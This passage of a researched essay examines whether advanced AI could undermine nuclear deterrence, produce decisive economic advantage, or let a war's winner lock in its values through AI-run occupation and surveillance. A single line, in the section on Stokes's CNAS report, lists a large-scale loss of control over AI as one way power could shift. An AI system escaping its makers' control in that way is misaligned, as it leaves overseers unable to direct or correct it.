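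### Attacking command systems

A state could try to stop its rival's order to fire instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system. The United States has acknowledged using cyber operations against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

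To disarm a nuclear power, a cyberattack would have to disable every route by which a launch order could travel, without anyone noticing in advance. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network, because the defender might mistake a rehearsal for the start of a war. Some routes don't depend on computers. Fearon suggests stricter isolation of nuclear networks from outside systems and printed tables of random codes. If each code is used only once, no computer can break it by calculation, though a spy could still steal the table.

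Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out its command. A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for causing a few minutes or hours of confusion while other weapons arrived.

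### Does AI undo the nuclear revolution?

A superintelligent AI might invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Fearon compares this argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat that country's nuclear deterrent, but thinks the country would then have even bigger problems.

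Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a rival whose nuclear forces were well prepared, because more intelligence would not remove certain limits. An AI cannot predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, so defenders can move their forces at random. It also cannot test a splendid first strike, so it cannot reliably estimate whether thousands of missiles, sensors and people would all perform as planned. Finally, the weapons it designs would still need factories to build them and trained crews to operate them.

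Critics mostly dispute his assumption that defenders would have time to respond. Pimpale argues that a country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce a new one, and estimates in the longer essay that such a country might be able to disarm a rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview, agrees that a very fast takeoff in AI could weaken deterrence, but she and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to hold if progress is slower.

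*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between them. It treats a nuclear arsenal as giving a country more time, which helps only if the country can use it to improve its own AI and weapons. On this view, China would probably stay safe because it has a strong AI industry, while Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would gradually fall behind.

The difficulty of testing is the best reason to side with Fearon. Faster research doesn't let the attacker test its plan in a real war beforehand, and many of the countermeasures are cheap. Pimpale's argument is stronger for countries with small arsenals and few places to hide them. But a would-be world government would have to succeed against all of its nuclear rivals. If it had a 90% chance of disarming each of eight countries, and the chances were independent, it would have a 43% chance of disarming them all.

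### Dominance without a battle

A state far ahead in AI might not have to attack anyone. It could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda and deniable sabotage to weaken its rivals. Strategists call this salami-slicing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares it with the Cold War, in which an expensive arms race helped bring down the Soviet Union without an American invasion.

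Salami-slicing, or making a series of small demands, is risky because nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke nuclear escalation. If each demand carried a 5% chance of escalation, 20 demands would carry a 64% chance. An AI that could predict how foreign leaders would react might reduce this risk, but those leaders could have AI advisers of their own.

The leader could also outgrow everyone else. Most past technological leads, such as Britain's in industrial machinery, faded as others copied the technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), presents a mathematical model of when an AGI lead would fade and when it would keep growing.

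The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks five gaps between them:

- technology (x), or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment (z), or how widely the bloc uses it
- hardware (h), or how much computing capacity the bloc has to run it
- capital (k), such as factories and machines
- income (y)

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps follow these equations:

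rate of change of x = λx × x + β × z

rate of change of z = ρ × x + λz × z

rate of change of h = μ × y + λh × h

y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)

The λ terms are usually negative and represent catching up, for example through imitation. The other terms can widen the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), better AI gets wider use (ρ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). If the leader runs short of hardware, only the AI it can run counts towards learning and income, and the shortage slows further deployment.

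Suppose that both blocs have enough hardware, that λx and λz are both −0.2, and that the leader starts with a twofold lead in both technology and deployment. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each lead shrinks to 1.4-fold after about seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each lead grows to fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen. Because the same starting lead can shrink or grow, a government can't predict from its size alone whether it will last.

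Sytsma calls this kind of self-reinforcing lead a "decisive economic advantage". Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. About half produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, while in roughly a fifth the lead faded. At a hundredfold gap, a leader spending 10% of its income on AI hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's entire economy produces in ten.

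| Route to a hundredfold gap | What keeps the lead growing | Condition | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | Income buys hardware, which allows wider use and more learning | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | 80 |
| Development flywheel | Wider use improves AI, and better AI gets wider use | βρ > λxλz | 2 |

The last two conditions apply when technology would otherwise spread to the follower (λx below zero) and capital adjusts quickly. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years by the first route and 14.5 years by the others.

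These results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. The study drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations assumed that a technology lead would be self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The simulations therefore show that economic dominance would be likely in this model if AI progress were strongly self-reinforcing in one bloc and unlikely otherwise, not that it has a 50% chance of happening.

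Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong campaign to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier worked better in both sets of cases. But the follower might not recognise the danger early enough, because a small lead that will grow looks much like one that will fade.

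The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that its makers can control it. It leaves out alliances and other countries. It also assumes that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. If having more to imitate made imitation easier, the gap might stop growing at some very high level.

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not amount to coercive dominance and may not be permanent. A hundredfold gap in income would not by itself destroy a rival's submarines, but the richer state could pay for the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes. The gap could also leave the rival with only its nuclear weapons to bargain with. The rival might survive for a long time as a poor, isolated state. It would still prevent a single world government, but it could do little to influence events outside its borders.

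### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addresses the step that Sytsma's model leaves out. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth, power or influence, and some of these efforts might fail.

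Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the other four. These may not all favour the country that gets AGI first. It might gain new weapons and then lose control of the system that designed them, or grow richer while mass unemployment divides its society.

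The report also separates four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. If a splendid first strike ever became possible, it would most likely be in the third phase. But the phases might blur together, because nobody may be able to tell exactly when a country gets AGI. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials could reasonably read those preparations as evidence that the United States expected AGI to be decisive.

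### When a state thinks its deterrent is failing

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments might not believe him. If a rival's AI seemed able to find submarines, it could make a state less confident that it could retaliate, as the retired American general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The state would not know how well the system worked, and the rival would have reason to exaggerate or conceal the system's abilities.

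Some governments are already reacting to smaller fears about their deterrents. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Liang (2026) reports that, according to American intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum it needs. Fearon thinks worries about American missile defence contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon. More missiles and new delivery methods can make a deterrent more secure, but they also give the other side new reasons to worry.

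Faster launch procedures are more dangerous. Suppose that a warning system always detects a real attack and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a convincing false alarm in a given month. If a leader thinks the chance of a real attack that month is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real. If the leader then decides that a rival's AI makes an attack possible, and raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000, that figure rises to about 50%. The leader is now much more likely to launch, even though the warning system hasn't changed.

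In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about a first strike at the time. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found that, on generous assumptions, new missiles might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. An officer who had seen reports that AI could track every Soviet submarine might have been less willing to wait.

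Beliefs about AI could affect how much governments leave nuclear decisions to people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how expectations of technological progress influence the risks that states take when they add AI to nuclear systems. A government that thought it was falling behind might automate warning or launch decisions before it had properly tested the systems making them.

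A leader might also make the opposite mistake and trust an AI that claimed to know the location of every enemy weapon. Lalwani doubts that an American president would accept such a claim without question, with good reason, given the arithmetic of a first strike. A dictator whose officials were afraid to disagree might be easier to convince, especially if the AI had been right about everything else.

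A frightened state might strike first, for the same reasons states start preventive wars, or threaten nuclear war over disputes it would once have let pass. Pimpale thinks a country with a large AI lead would have no incentive to accept limits on satellites or interceptors, because only its rival would benefit. But a panicked rival would target the leading country's cities, so that country would also benefit from leaving its rival confident that it could still retaliate.

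## What the winner of a great power war could impose

The winner of a great power war gets a rare chance to set new rules for everyone else. Past winners could make only limited use of this chance because they quarrelled among themselves, ran short of money and troops, and other countries caught up with them. A winner with advanced AI might escape some of these limits.

### Hegemonic war

A hegemonic war is a war among leading states that decides who sets the rules of the international order. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) takes the idea from Thucydides' history of the fifth-century BCE war between Athens and Sparta. A dominant state writes rules that suit it. If economic and technological change then strengthens a rival, the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and the two states may fight over who writes the next set.

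Gilpin did not think any winner could remain dominant permanently. Rivals copy the leader's technology, and defending the order costs the leader more and more. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro sums up this view of history as "Much change, little progress." To end this cycle through lock-in, the winner would have to stop its technology from spreading. Sytsma's simulations don't settle whether it could, because an AI lead in them can either reinforce itself or fade.

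### How victors have written the rules

In 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia beat Napoleon for the second time. They put a king back on the French throne, took away France's conquests, charged it 700 million francs and occupied part of the country for three years. Then they invited France to join their regular meetings.

The winners of the First World War were harsher but less persistent. They limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned it from having tanks and military aircraft, and sent inspectors to check. They also founded the League of Nations, but the US Senate kept the United States out. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, the inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler openly brought back conscription in 1935.

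After the Second World War, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan, tried many of their leaders and rebuilt their governments. Five of the winners also took permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. Each can veto resolutions and any change to the UN Charter that would remove its seat. Britain and France still have their seats more than 80 years later, although Germany and Japan now have larger economies. But the settlement did not preserve all the regimes that made it, and its rules stayed in place after some of them lost power. The Chinese communists took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991.

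Winners have often held back from using all their power. Political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* argues that the kind of order they build depends on whether they can make commitments and restrain themselves. A state that has just won a major war is usually near the peak of its power, and weaker states fear that it will either dominate or abandon them. If it binds itself through shared institutions, they have less reason to resist, and the order may survive when its power declines. According to *Pushing Restraint*, a review in The National Interest, Ikenberry sees a new use of such institutions in all three postwar settlements he studies. Another review, Talbert (2019), notes the paradox that winners since 1648 have had the most success when they limited their own power.

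This restraint makes sense for a winner that expects to decline and needs other countries' cooperation in the meantime. A winner whose AI lead seemed permanent might not expect to decline or to need that cooperation. It could still choose restraint on principle, but its defeated rivals would find little reason in Ikenberry's history to count on that.

### Waves of democracy, fascism and communism

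Hegemonic wars also change the political systems of countries that took little part in them. In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) tested whether sudden shifts in power among leading states set off waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century. He found strong statistical support for the idea, even after allowing for conditions inside each country and the influence of its neighbours. When he measured power by GDP instead of a broader index of national capability, the effect on democracy remained significant in five of six versions of the test.

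Gunitsky describes three ways in which a rising power spreads its type of government:

- **Force.** The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on eastern Europe after 1945.
- **Incentives.** The Marshall Plan rewarded western European countries for choosing democracy over communism, with aid worth about $150 billion in today's money, according to 80,000 Hours.
- **Imitation.** A war or an economic crisis shows foreigners which systems perform well. After the First World War, more than a dozen new European states adopted parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage, although the United States did little to make them. In the 1930s, Germany's recovery from the Great Depression made fascism look attractive.

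The democratic waves did not last. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, describes the collapse after the First World War as total and later ones as partial, and gives four reasons for them. The broad coalitions that bring down an old regime break up once it has gone. Surviving autocrats learn how to protect themselves. Revolutions abroad inspire people to attempt their own where conditions are unfavorable. The great power that encouraged the change turns its attention elsewhere.

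Fascism and communism did not fade in this way. Gunitsky writes that outside armies overturned the fascist wave and that force upheld the communist one, in his reply to a discussion of his book *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*). Two waves are a small sample, but they suggest that a dictatorship imposed by a winner can last as long as the winner is willing to send troops.

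The end of the Cold War fits the theory less well. Kyle Lascurettes, one of the reviewers, points out that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States on the capability index in the mid-1980s. Its score fell sharply only after 1988, so the loss of eastern Europe may have caused much of the Soviet decline instead of resulting from it. Gunitsky accepts that reforms inside the Soviet Union may have started the process, but argues that the country's decline still set off changes in many others. The theory also relies on only four big shocks in one century, two of which were not wars.

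### How often one power has dominated

Other states might arm or form alliances to stop a winner that tried to dominate everyone. Political scientists call this balancing, and many have treated it as close to a law of international politics. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) argues that this view comes almost entirely from modern European history and the twentieth century, and tests it in other places and periods.

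| System of states | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BCE | Rome defeated its rivals one after another |
| India | 600–232 BCE | The Mauryan Empire took over most of the subcontinent |
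| China | Up to 221 BCE | The state of Qin conquered all the others |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China usually stood at the top of a hierarchy without conquering most of its neighbours |

Domination was the usual outcome. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that a balance is normal.

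Balancing can fail even when every state would be better off if all joined. Suppose five states face a would-be conqueror, and each one that joins a coalition raises the chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points. Each state values its independence at 100 and loses 15 by joining. If all five join, the chance rises by 50 points, which is worth 50 to each state. But a state's own joining is worth only 10 to it, less than the 15 it loses, so each would rather leave the fighting to the others.

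The prospect of lock-in should make balancing easier. If defeat would be permanent, and each of the five states valued its independence at 200, contributing would be worth 20 to each state and all five would join. The conqueror could still break up the coalition by offering one or two members a separate deal worth more than 5. Qin used such bribery and divide-and-conquer tactics. States may also disagree about who the real threat is, or fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger power far away.

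Kaufman and his co-editors use "domination" to mean something short of total control. They count a state as a hegemon if it controls other states' foreign policies, and even Rome coexisted with the Parthian Empire to its east. None of their cases involved nuclear weapons, which let a country without allies deter a much stronger one. Their evidence is a good reason not to rely on coalitions forming automatically, but we can learn little from it about the chance of world conquest today.

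One of their explanations for Europe's balance of power is more worrying. New powers kept joining from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, and helped stop whichever state was about to dominate the centre. Today's system already covers the whole world, so no outside power is left to join.

### Why winning coalitions split

A coalition that defeats a would-be conqueror often breaks up soon afterwards, because its members no longer share an enemy and the strongest start to worry about each other. In January 1815, during the Congress of Vienna, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France against their wartime partners, Russia and Prussia. After the First World War, the United States withdrew from the coalition that had defeated Germany.

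The most important split between winners came after 1945. American and Soviet soldiers met as allies on the river Elbe in April 1945, but by June 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. The Americans turned West Germany and Japan into allies, and the Soviet Union kept control of most of eastern Europe. This division was a disaster for the people under Soviet rule, but it meant neither winner could run the world.

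The distribution of AI within a winning coalition could matter as much as the victory, because members that depended on the leader's AI might find it hard to break away. If the United States won a war with China, its allies might finish it with air defences, factories and government offices that all ran on American models and American-controlled chips, which the United States could switch off. But Britain and France would still have their nuclear weapons, and the United States might have given its allies full copies of its models during the war, which would make them less dependent.

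### What it costs to hold a conquered country

A winner that wants to rule its defeated rivals has to pay for soldiers, police and administrators. Gilpin used the term "loss-of-strength gradient" for the way a state's power weakens with distance, and empires have tended to grow when better transport and government reduced that loss.

Scholars disagree about whether conquering a modern economy is still profitable. Kaufman and colleagues cite Valerie Bunce and Stephen Brooks for the view that conquests now cost more than they bring in. The Soviet Union, for example, ended up supplying eastern Europe with cheap oil. Brooks adds that a conqueror can't easily seize the value of a company whose suppliers are spread over many countries and whose main asset is its engineers' knowledge.

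The political scientist Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors can extract a great deal from industrial societies, because these societies produce far more than their people need to survive and modern communications and transport help the police. Nazi Germany took at least a third of France's national income at the peak of the occupation, and French officials and police did much of the work. Conquerors who are less willing to use violence get less. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, in January 1923, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate for eight months.

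The table compares three occupations of a country that produced 100 units a year before the war. The numbers are invented.

| Occupation | Output after the war | Share the occupier takes | Cost of control | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mostly comply | 60 | 30% | 10 | 8 |
| People resist | 30 | 20% | 15 | −9 |
| Machines do most of the work and policing | 60 | 70% | 5 | 37 |

The occupier gains in the first case and loses in the second because the people under occupation decide how hard to work and how much trouble to cause. In the third case they have much less say.

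A winner could instead install a friendly government and leave, but this often goes badly. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) compared countries whose governments a foreign power had overthrown with similar countries where this had not happened. On average, intervention did not make a country more democratic. Building new institutions worked better than only replacing the leader, but mostly in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions or had some experience of democracy. Conditions in West Germany and Japan were unusually favorable.

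Those results are about imposing democracy, which needs many people to accept the rules and take part. A totalitarian winner would need much less from the people it ruled. The Soviet Union kept communist governments in power in eastern Europe for four decades. It sent tanks into East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when it thought communist rule there was in danger. David Edelstein, another contributor to the discussion of *Aftershocks*, thinks reforms imposed by force tend to decay over time, sometimes violently, though in eastern Europe that took until 1989.

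### What AI would change for an occupier

A winner would probably start by disarming the losers and shutting down their AI programmes. For decades afterwards, AI could search satellite images, factory records and intercepted messages for signs of rearmament. The inspectors who monitored Germany in the 1920s had far less information, but disarmament failed mainly because the victors lacked the will to enforce it. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, French leaders knew at once but did not respond with force. AI monitoring could prevent rearmament only if the winner remained willing to act or let machines enforce the terms without human approval.

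Next, the winner would have to find people who resisted. Foreign occupiers usually don't speak the language well or know whom to trust, so they depend on local police and informers. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. At that ratio, a country with China's population would need nearly 8 million. AI that could translate, listen and recognise faces could do most of their work, so the occupier would need far fewer local collaborators.

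Automated labour would then take away the occupied population's best means of bargaining. France found the Ruhr occupation so frustrating because it needed Germans to dig the coal it wanted. A winner whose machines could dig the coal would not have that problem, and might not even want to occupy the cities. If AI already did most of the work at home, the winner would gain little from foreign workers, and might just take the minerals and energy it wanted, ban advanced AI and leave everyone else alone.

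Autonomous forces would help an occupier most by making up for a shortage of soldiers. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum for fighting an insurgency. By that standard, a country of 1.4 billion people would require 28 million soldiers and police, more than twenty times the size of America's active armed forces. Drones and robots could fill those posts. Democracies have often left foreign wars because voters grew tired of the deaths and the expense, and cheap machines would reduce both.

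But some occupiers retreat even when they have the troops to stay. Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 because Gorbachev would not use the troops he had there, and he could have refused to use robots too. An AI-run occupation would last only as long as whoever controlled it wanted it to, so the winner would also have to keep its own future leaders from deciding to end it.

The occupier would be weakest in the first few years. It would still need human soldiers and local helpers, because the war would probably have destroyed much of the industry that makes the machines that could replace them. A state that had won only by surviving a nuclear exchange might have too few working factories and officials left to govern itself, let alone anyone else.

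### Total victory and locked-in values

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), by the researcher Stephen Clare, argues that total victory in a great power war could let the winner lock in its values. Winners have always shaped the world that followed, often with lasting effects, and new technology could make those effects permanent. Clare suggests that a regime might use better surveillance, use genetic engineering to make its population docile or extend its leaders' lives, or be ruled by AIs that never die. He thought such lock-in very unlikely even if a war happened.

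Even a democratic winner could cause a disaster by locking in its values, if those values are far from the best ones. A country that had permanently locked in the values of 1815, for example, might have kept slavery.

Doing this requires a total victory, and a war between nuclear powers would more likely end in a ceasefire that left the loser's government and missiles in place. Edelstein suggests that, because of nuclear weapons, future changes of leadership among the great powers may happen without a major war, which may leave no clear winner to impose anything. Clare's scenario therefore mostly depends on AI undermining nuclear deterrence first.

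The Allied victory in 1945 is a counterexample. The Allies won completely, and the United States came out of the war with the world's largest economy and the only atomic bombs. It then helped rebuild its enemies as democracies and ended the occupation of Japan in 1952. An 80,000 Hours profile, also by Clare, uses this case to show that a war's effect on the long-run future is not always bad, but adds that an authoritarian winner might use digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide.

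American leaders were generous partly because many of them believed in democracy, but they also wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, and running Germany and Japan indefinitely would have been expensive. Gunitsky suggests that a rising power gets most involved in other countries' affairs when it faces few constraints and a serious threat, as the United States did after 1945. A winner with a monopoly on advanced AI would face few constraints but no serious threat, so it might lose interest in how other countries governed themselves, as Gunitsky thinks the United States partly did in the 1990s. It would also not need allies and could easily pay for an occupation. How it treated other countries would then depend much more on its own beliefs than it did for the United States in 1945, and if those beliefs were totalitarian, it would have no other reason for restraint.

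### The disarmament dilemma

A great power that cuts its forces to reduce tension might prevent a war, but it would be more likely to lose if war came anyway. If so much depends on who wins, disarming could make the worst outcome more likely. Clare gives the example of the years before the Second World War. If the rise of fascism was inevitable, more military spending by Britain and the United States would have been good for the long run, even if it had made war somewhat more likely, because it would have raised the chance of beating Hitler.

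The chance that the worse side wins a war is

P(worse side wins a war) = P(war) × P(worse side wins, given war)

If the chance of war is 20% and the worse side would win 30% of the time, the chance of the worse side winning a war is 6%. If disarming cuts the chance of war to 15% but raises the worse side's chance of winning to 50%, that risk rises to 7.5%. With a 15% chance of war, disarming lowers the risk only if the worse side's chance of winning stays below 40%. This calculation leaves out surrender without a fight, which becomes more likely when one side is much weaker.

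Having more weapons is not always safer. A war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people whoever won, and Clare thought in 2022 that dangerous new weapons were a much bigger part of the risk than lock-in. Because of the security dilemma, an arms build-up can also raise the chance of war without improving anyone's chance of winning.

A country can partly escape the dilemma by making itself hard to defeat without becoming better able to attack others, for example by hardening its data centres, though a totalitarian regime could do the same.

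Governments also disagree about which side's victory would be worse. Chinese leaders could use the same formula with the United States as the dangerous winner and conclude that they should arm too.

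## How war changes who holds power inside a state

Governments change while they fight, which is one reason it is hard to judge which side's victory would be worse. The First World War concentrated power in Germany, where two generals, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, in July 1917 forced out the civilian chancellor who had been in office when the war began in 1914. It spread power in Britain, where about four in ten men could not vote when the war began and nearly all of them gained the vote in 1918. Which way power shifts depends largely on how much rulers need the cooperation of ordinary people, and AI could reduce that need.

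### The garrison state

*The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941) describes a world in which soldiers, or "specialists on violence", have replaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. Because modern war depends on factories, personnel offices and propaganda, officers would learn the skills of civilian managers. They would abolish legislatures and replace elections with plebiscites that allowed only unanimous support. Everyone would have a duty to work, and anyone who didn't fit in would have to obey or die. Lasswell considered this future probable but not inevitable, and noted that no state had yet combined military rule with modern technology.

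Even these rulers would depend on the people below them, because workers can easily sabotage an assembly line and air raids endanger civilians as well as soldiers. Lasswell therefore expected the rulers to work hard at morale and to narrow the gap between rich and poor. But he expected the state to treat unskilled manual workers with much less consideration and force many into labour gangs, because machines had already made their labour less valuable in factories and it would lose value in war too. If AI did to most workers what machines had done to the unskilled, his reasoning about the unskilled would apply to nearly everyone.

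### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expanded in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but never back to where it would otherwise have been. Officials and companies that gained from wartime programmes defended them, and Congress left many of the laws in place. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany, and President Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every American bank. The Espionage Act of 1917 is also still in force.

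Legislatures often give up power at the start of a war. According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties*, the French parliament granted the government extraordinary powers on 4 August 1914 and adjourned the same day without setting a date to return. The Austrian parliament had stopped meeting before the war and did not sit again until May 1917, which weakened civilian ministers relative to the army. But French deputies grew uneasy as the war continued. In 1915 they won a promise that the government would not adjourn them again, and they questioned ministers about strategy and weapons in closed committees.

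Governments do give up some wartime powers. From 1942, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps, and it closed the last camp in 1946. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and scrapped them in 1952. Higgs's evidence comes from one country, and he was mostly concerned with the size and reach of government, which is different from tyranny. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the American one, without becoming any less democratic. The powers that matter most for lock-in are those that help a government avoid being replaced, such as censorship, secret surveillance and control of the army.

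### Why the Cold War did not make America a garrison state

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that America avoided becoming Lasswell's garrison state during four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union because many Americans distrusted strong government and the constitution gave them plenty of chances to block it. Congress refused to adopt President Truman's plan for universal military training. Resistance to taxes limited military budgets, which peaked at about 14% of national output in 1953. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies and never set up an agency to plan the whole economy. The draft ended in 1973. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win the Cold War because they kept its economy healthier than the Soviet one.

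During the Cold War, fear of a great power war damaged democracy in the United States, and a long war might have damaged it more. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt domestic political groups, and its agents tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.

The limits Friedberg describes also worked because the government had to ask for higher taxes and conscription, and people resisted both. A government with AI soldiers and a booming automated economy would need much less from its people. Private ownership of the arms industry could still limit the government if it left advanced AI in private hands.

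### Regimes born in revolution

Some dictatorships come out of a war stronger than they went in. In June 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Stalin withdrew to his country house. By one account, he seemed to expect arrest when party leaders came to see him. They left him in charge, although his refusal to prepare for the invasion had helped cause the disaster.

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, attribute such loyalty to how the regime began. They study dictatorships that came from violent social revolutions, in which a mass movement overthrows the old rulers, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers use force to remake society. They count 20 of these among 355 autocracies since 1900, including Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted 30 years or more, compared with 19% of other autocracies.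 Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* puts the average lifespan at nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and about 15 for other autocracies.

In their explanation, a new government that seizes property, attacks religion or tries to export its revolution soon provokes armed resistance. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. If the regime survives, the danger keeps its leaders together, because leaving the party looks like treason. Leon Trotsky despised Stalin but pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had excluded him, at a time when opposition might have succeeded. The war also produces a large army whose commanders are revolutionaries. In Cuba, the same people ran the government and the armed forces, so the army had little reason to overthrow the government. And the fighting lets the regime destroy parties, churches and other organisations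 that might later lead a revolt.

War can also destroy such regimes. Romanian troops ended the Hungarian Soviet Republic in 1919 after about five months, and foreign forces removed the Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government. Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries who moderated their policies to avoid a war, as in Bolivia and Algeria, faced less conflict at first but built weaker regimes. Algeria's regime has nevertheless ruled since 1962.

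With only 20 cases, it is hard to tell how much of this durability comes from war. The figures compare revolutionary regimes with other autocracies, rather than comparing regimes that fought wars with those that didn't. Revolutionaries tough enough to win power against the odds might have kept it even without a war. Levitsky and Way also leave out Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, because the leaders of both regimes took office through existing institutions with help from state officials. Levitsky and Way's evidence therefore doesn't cover movements that take over an existing great power in this way, which 80,000 Hours considers the most likely route.

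Even durable revolutionary regimes fall far short of lock-in. Their 71% chance of lasting 30 years corresponds to a constant collapse risk of about 1.1% a year, compared with 5.4% for other autocracies. At 1.1% a year, about a third of revolutionary regimes would last a century, and only 1 in 90,000 would last a thousand years. These regimes weaken partly because the veterans who shared the original danger grow old and die, a problem that loyal AI commanders would remove.

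### What mass armies won for citizens

Rulers who needed millions of soldiers often had to give something in return. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) has figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the figures for years when these states were at war.

| Century | Average army | Average share of the population | Largest army |
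|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 362,000 |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 732,000 |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 2 million |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 3.4% | 12.5 million |

Onorato and colleagues find a significant jump in army size across the great powers after 1859, when France first made major military use of railways. They find no such jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched through. Most great powers then closed the loopholes that let richer men avoid service. Austria-Hungary made conscription universal in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Armies shrank again after about 1970, as guided missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely, though the evidence that missiles caused the decline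 is weaker.

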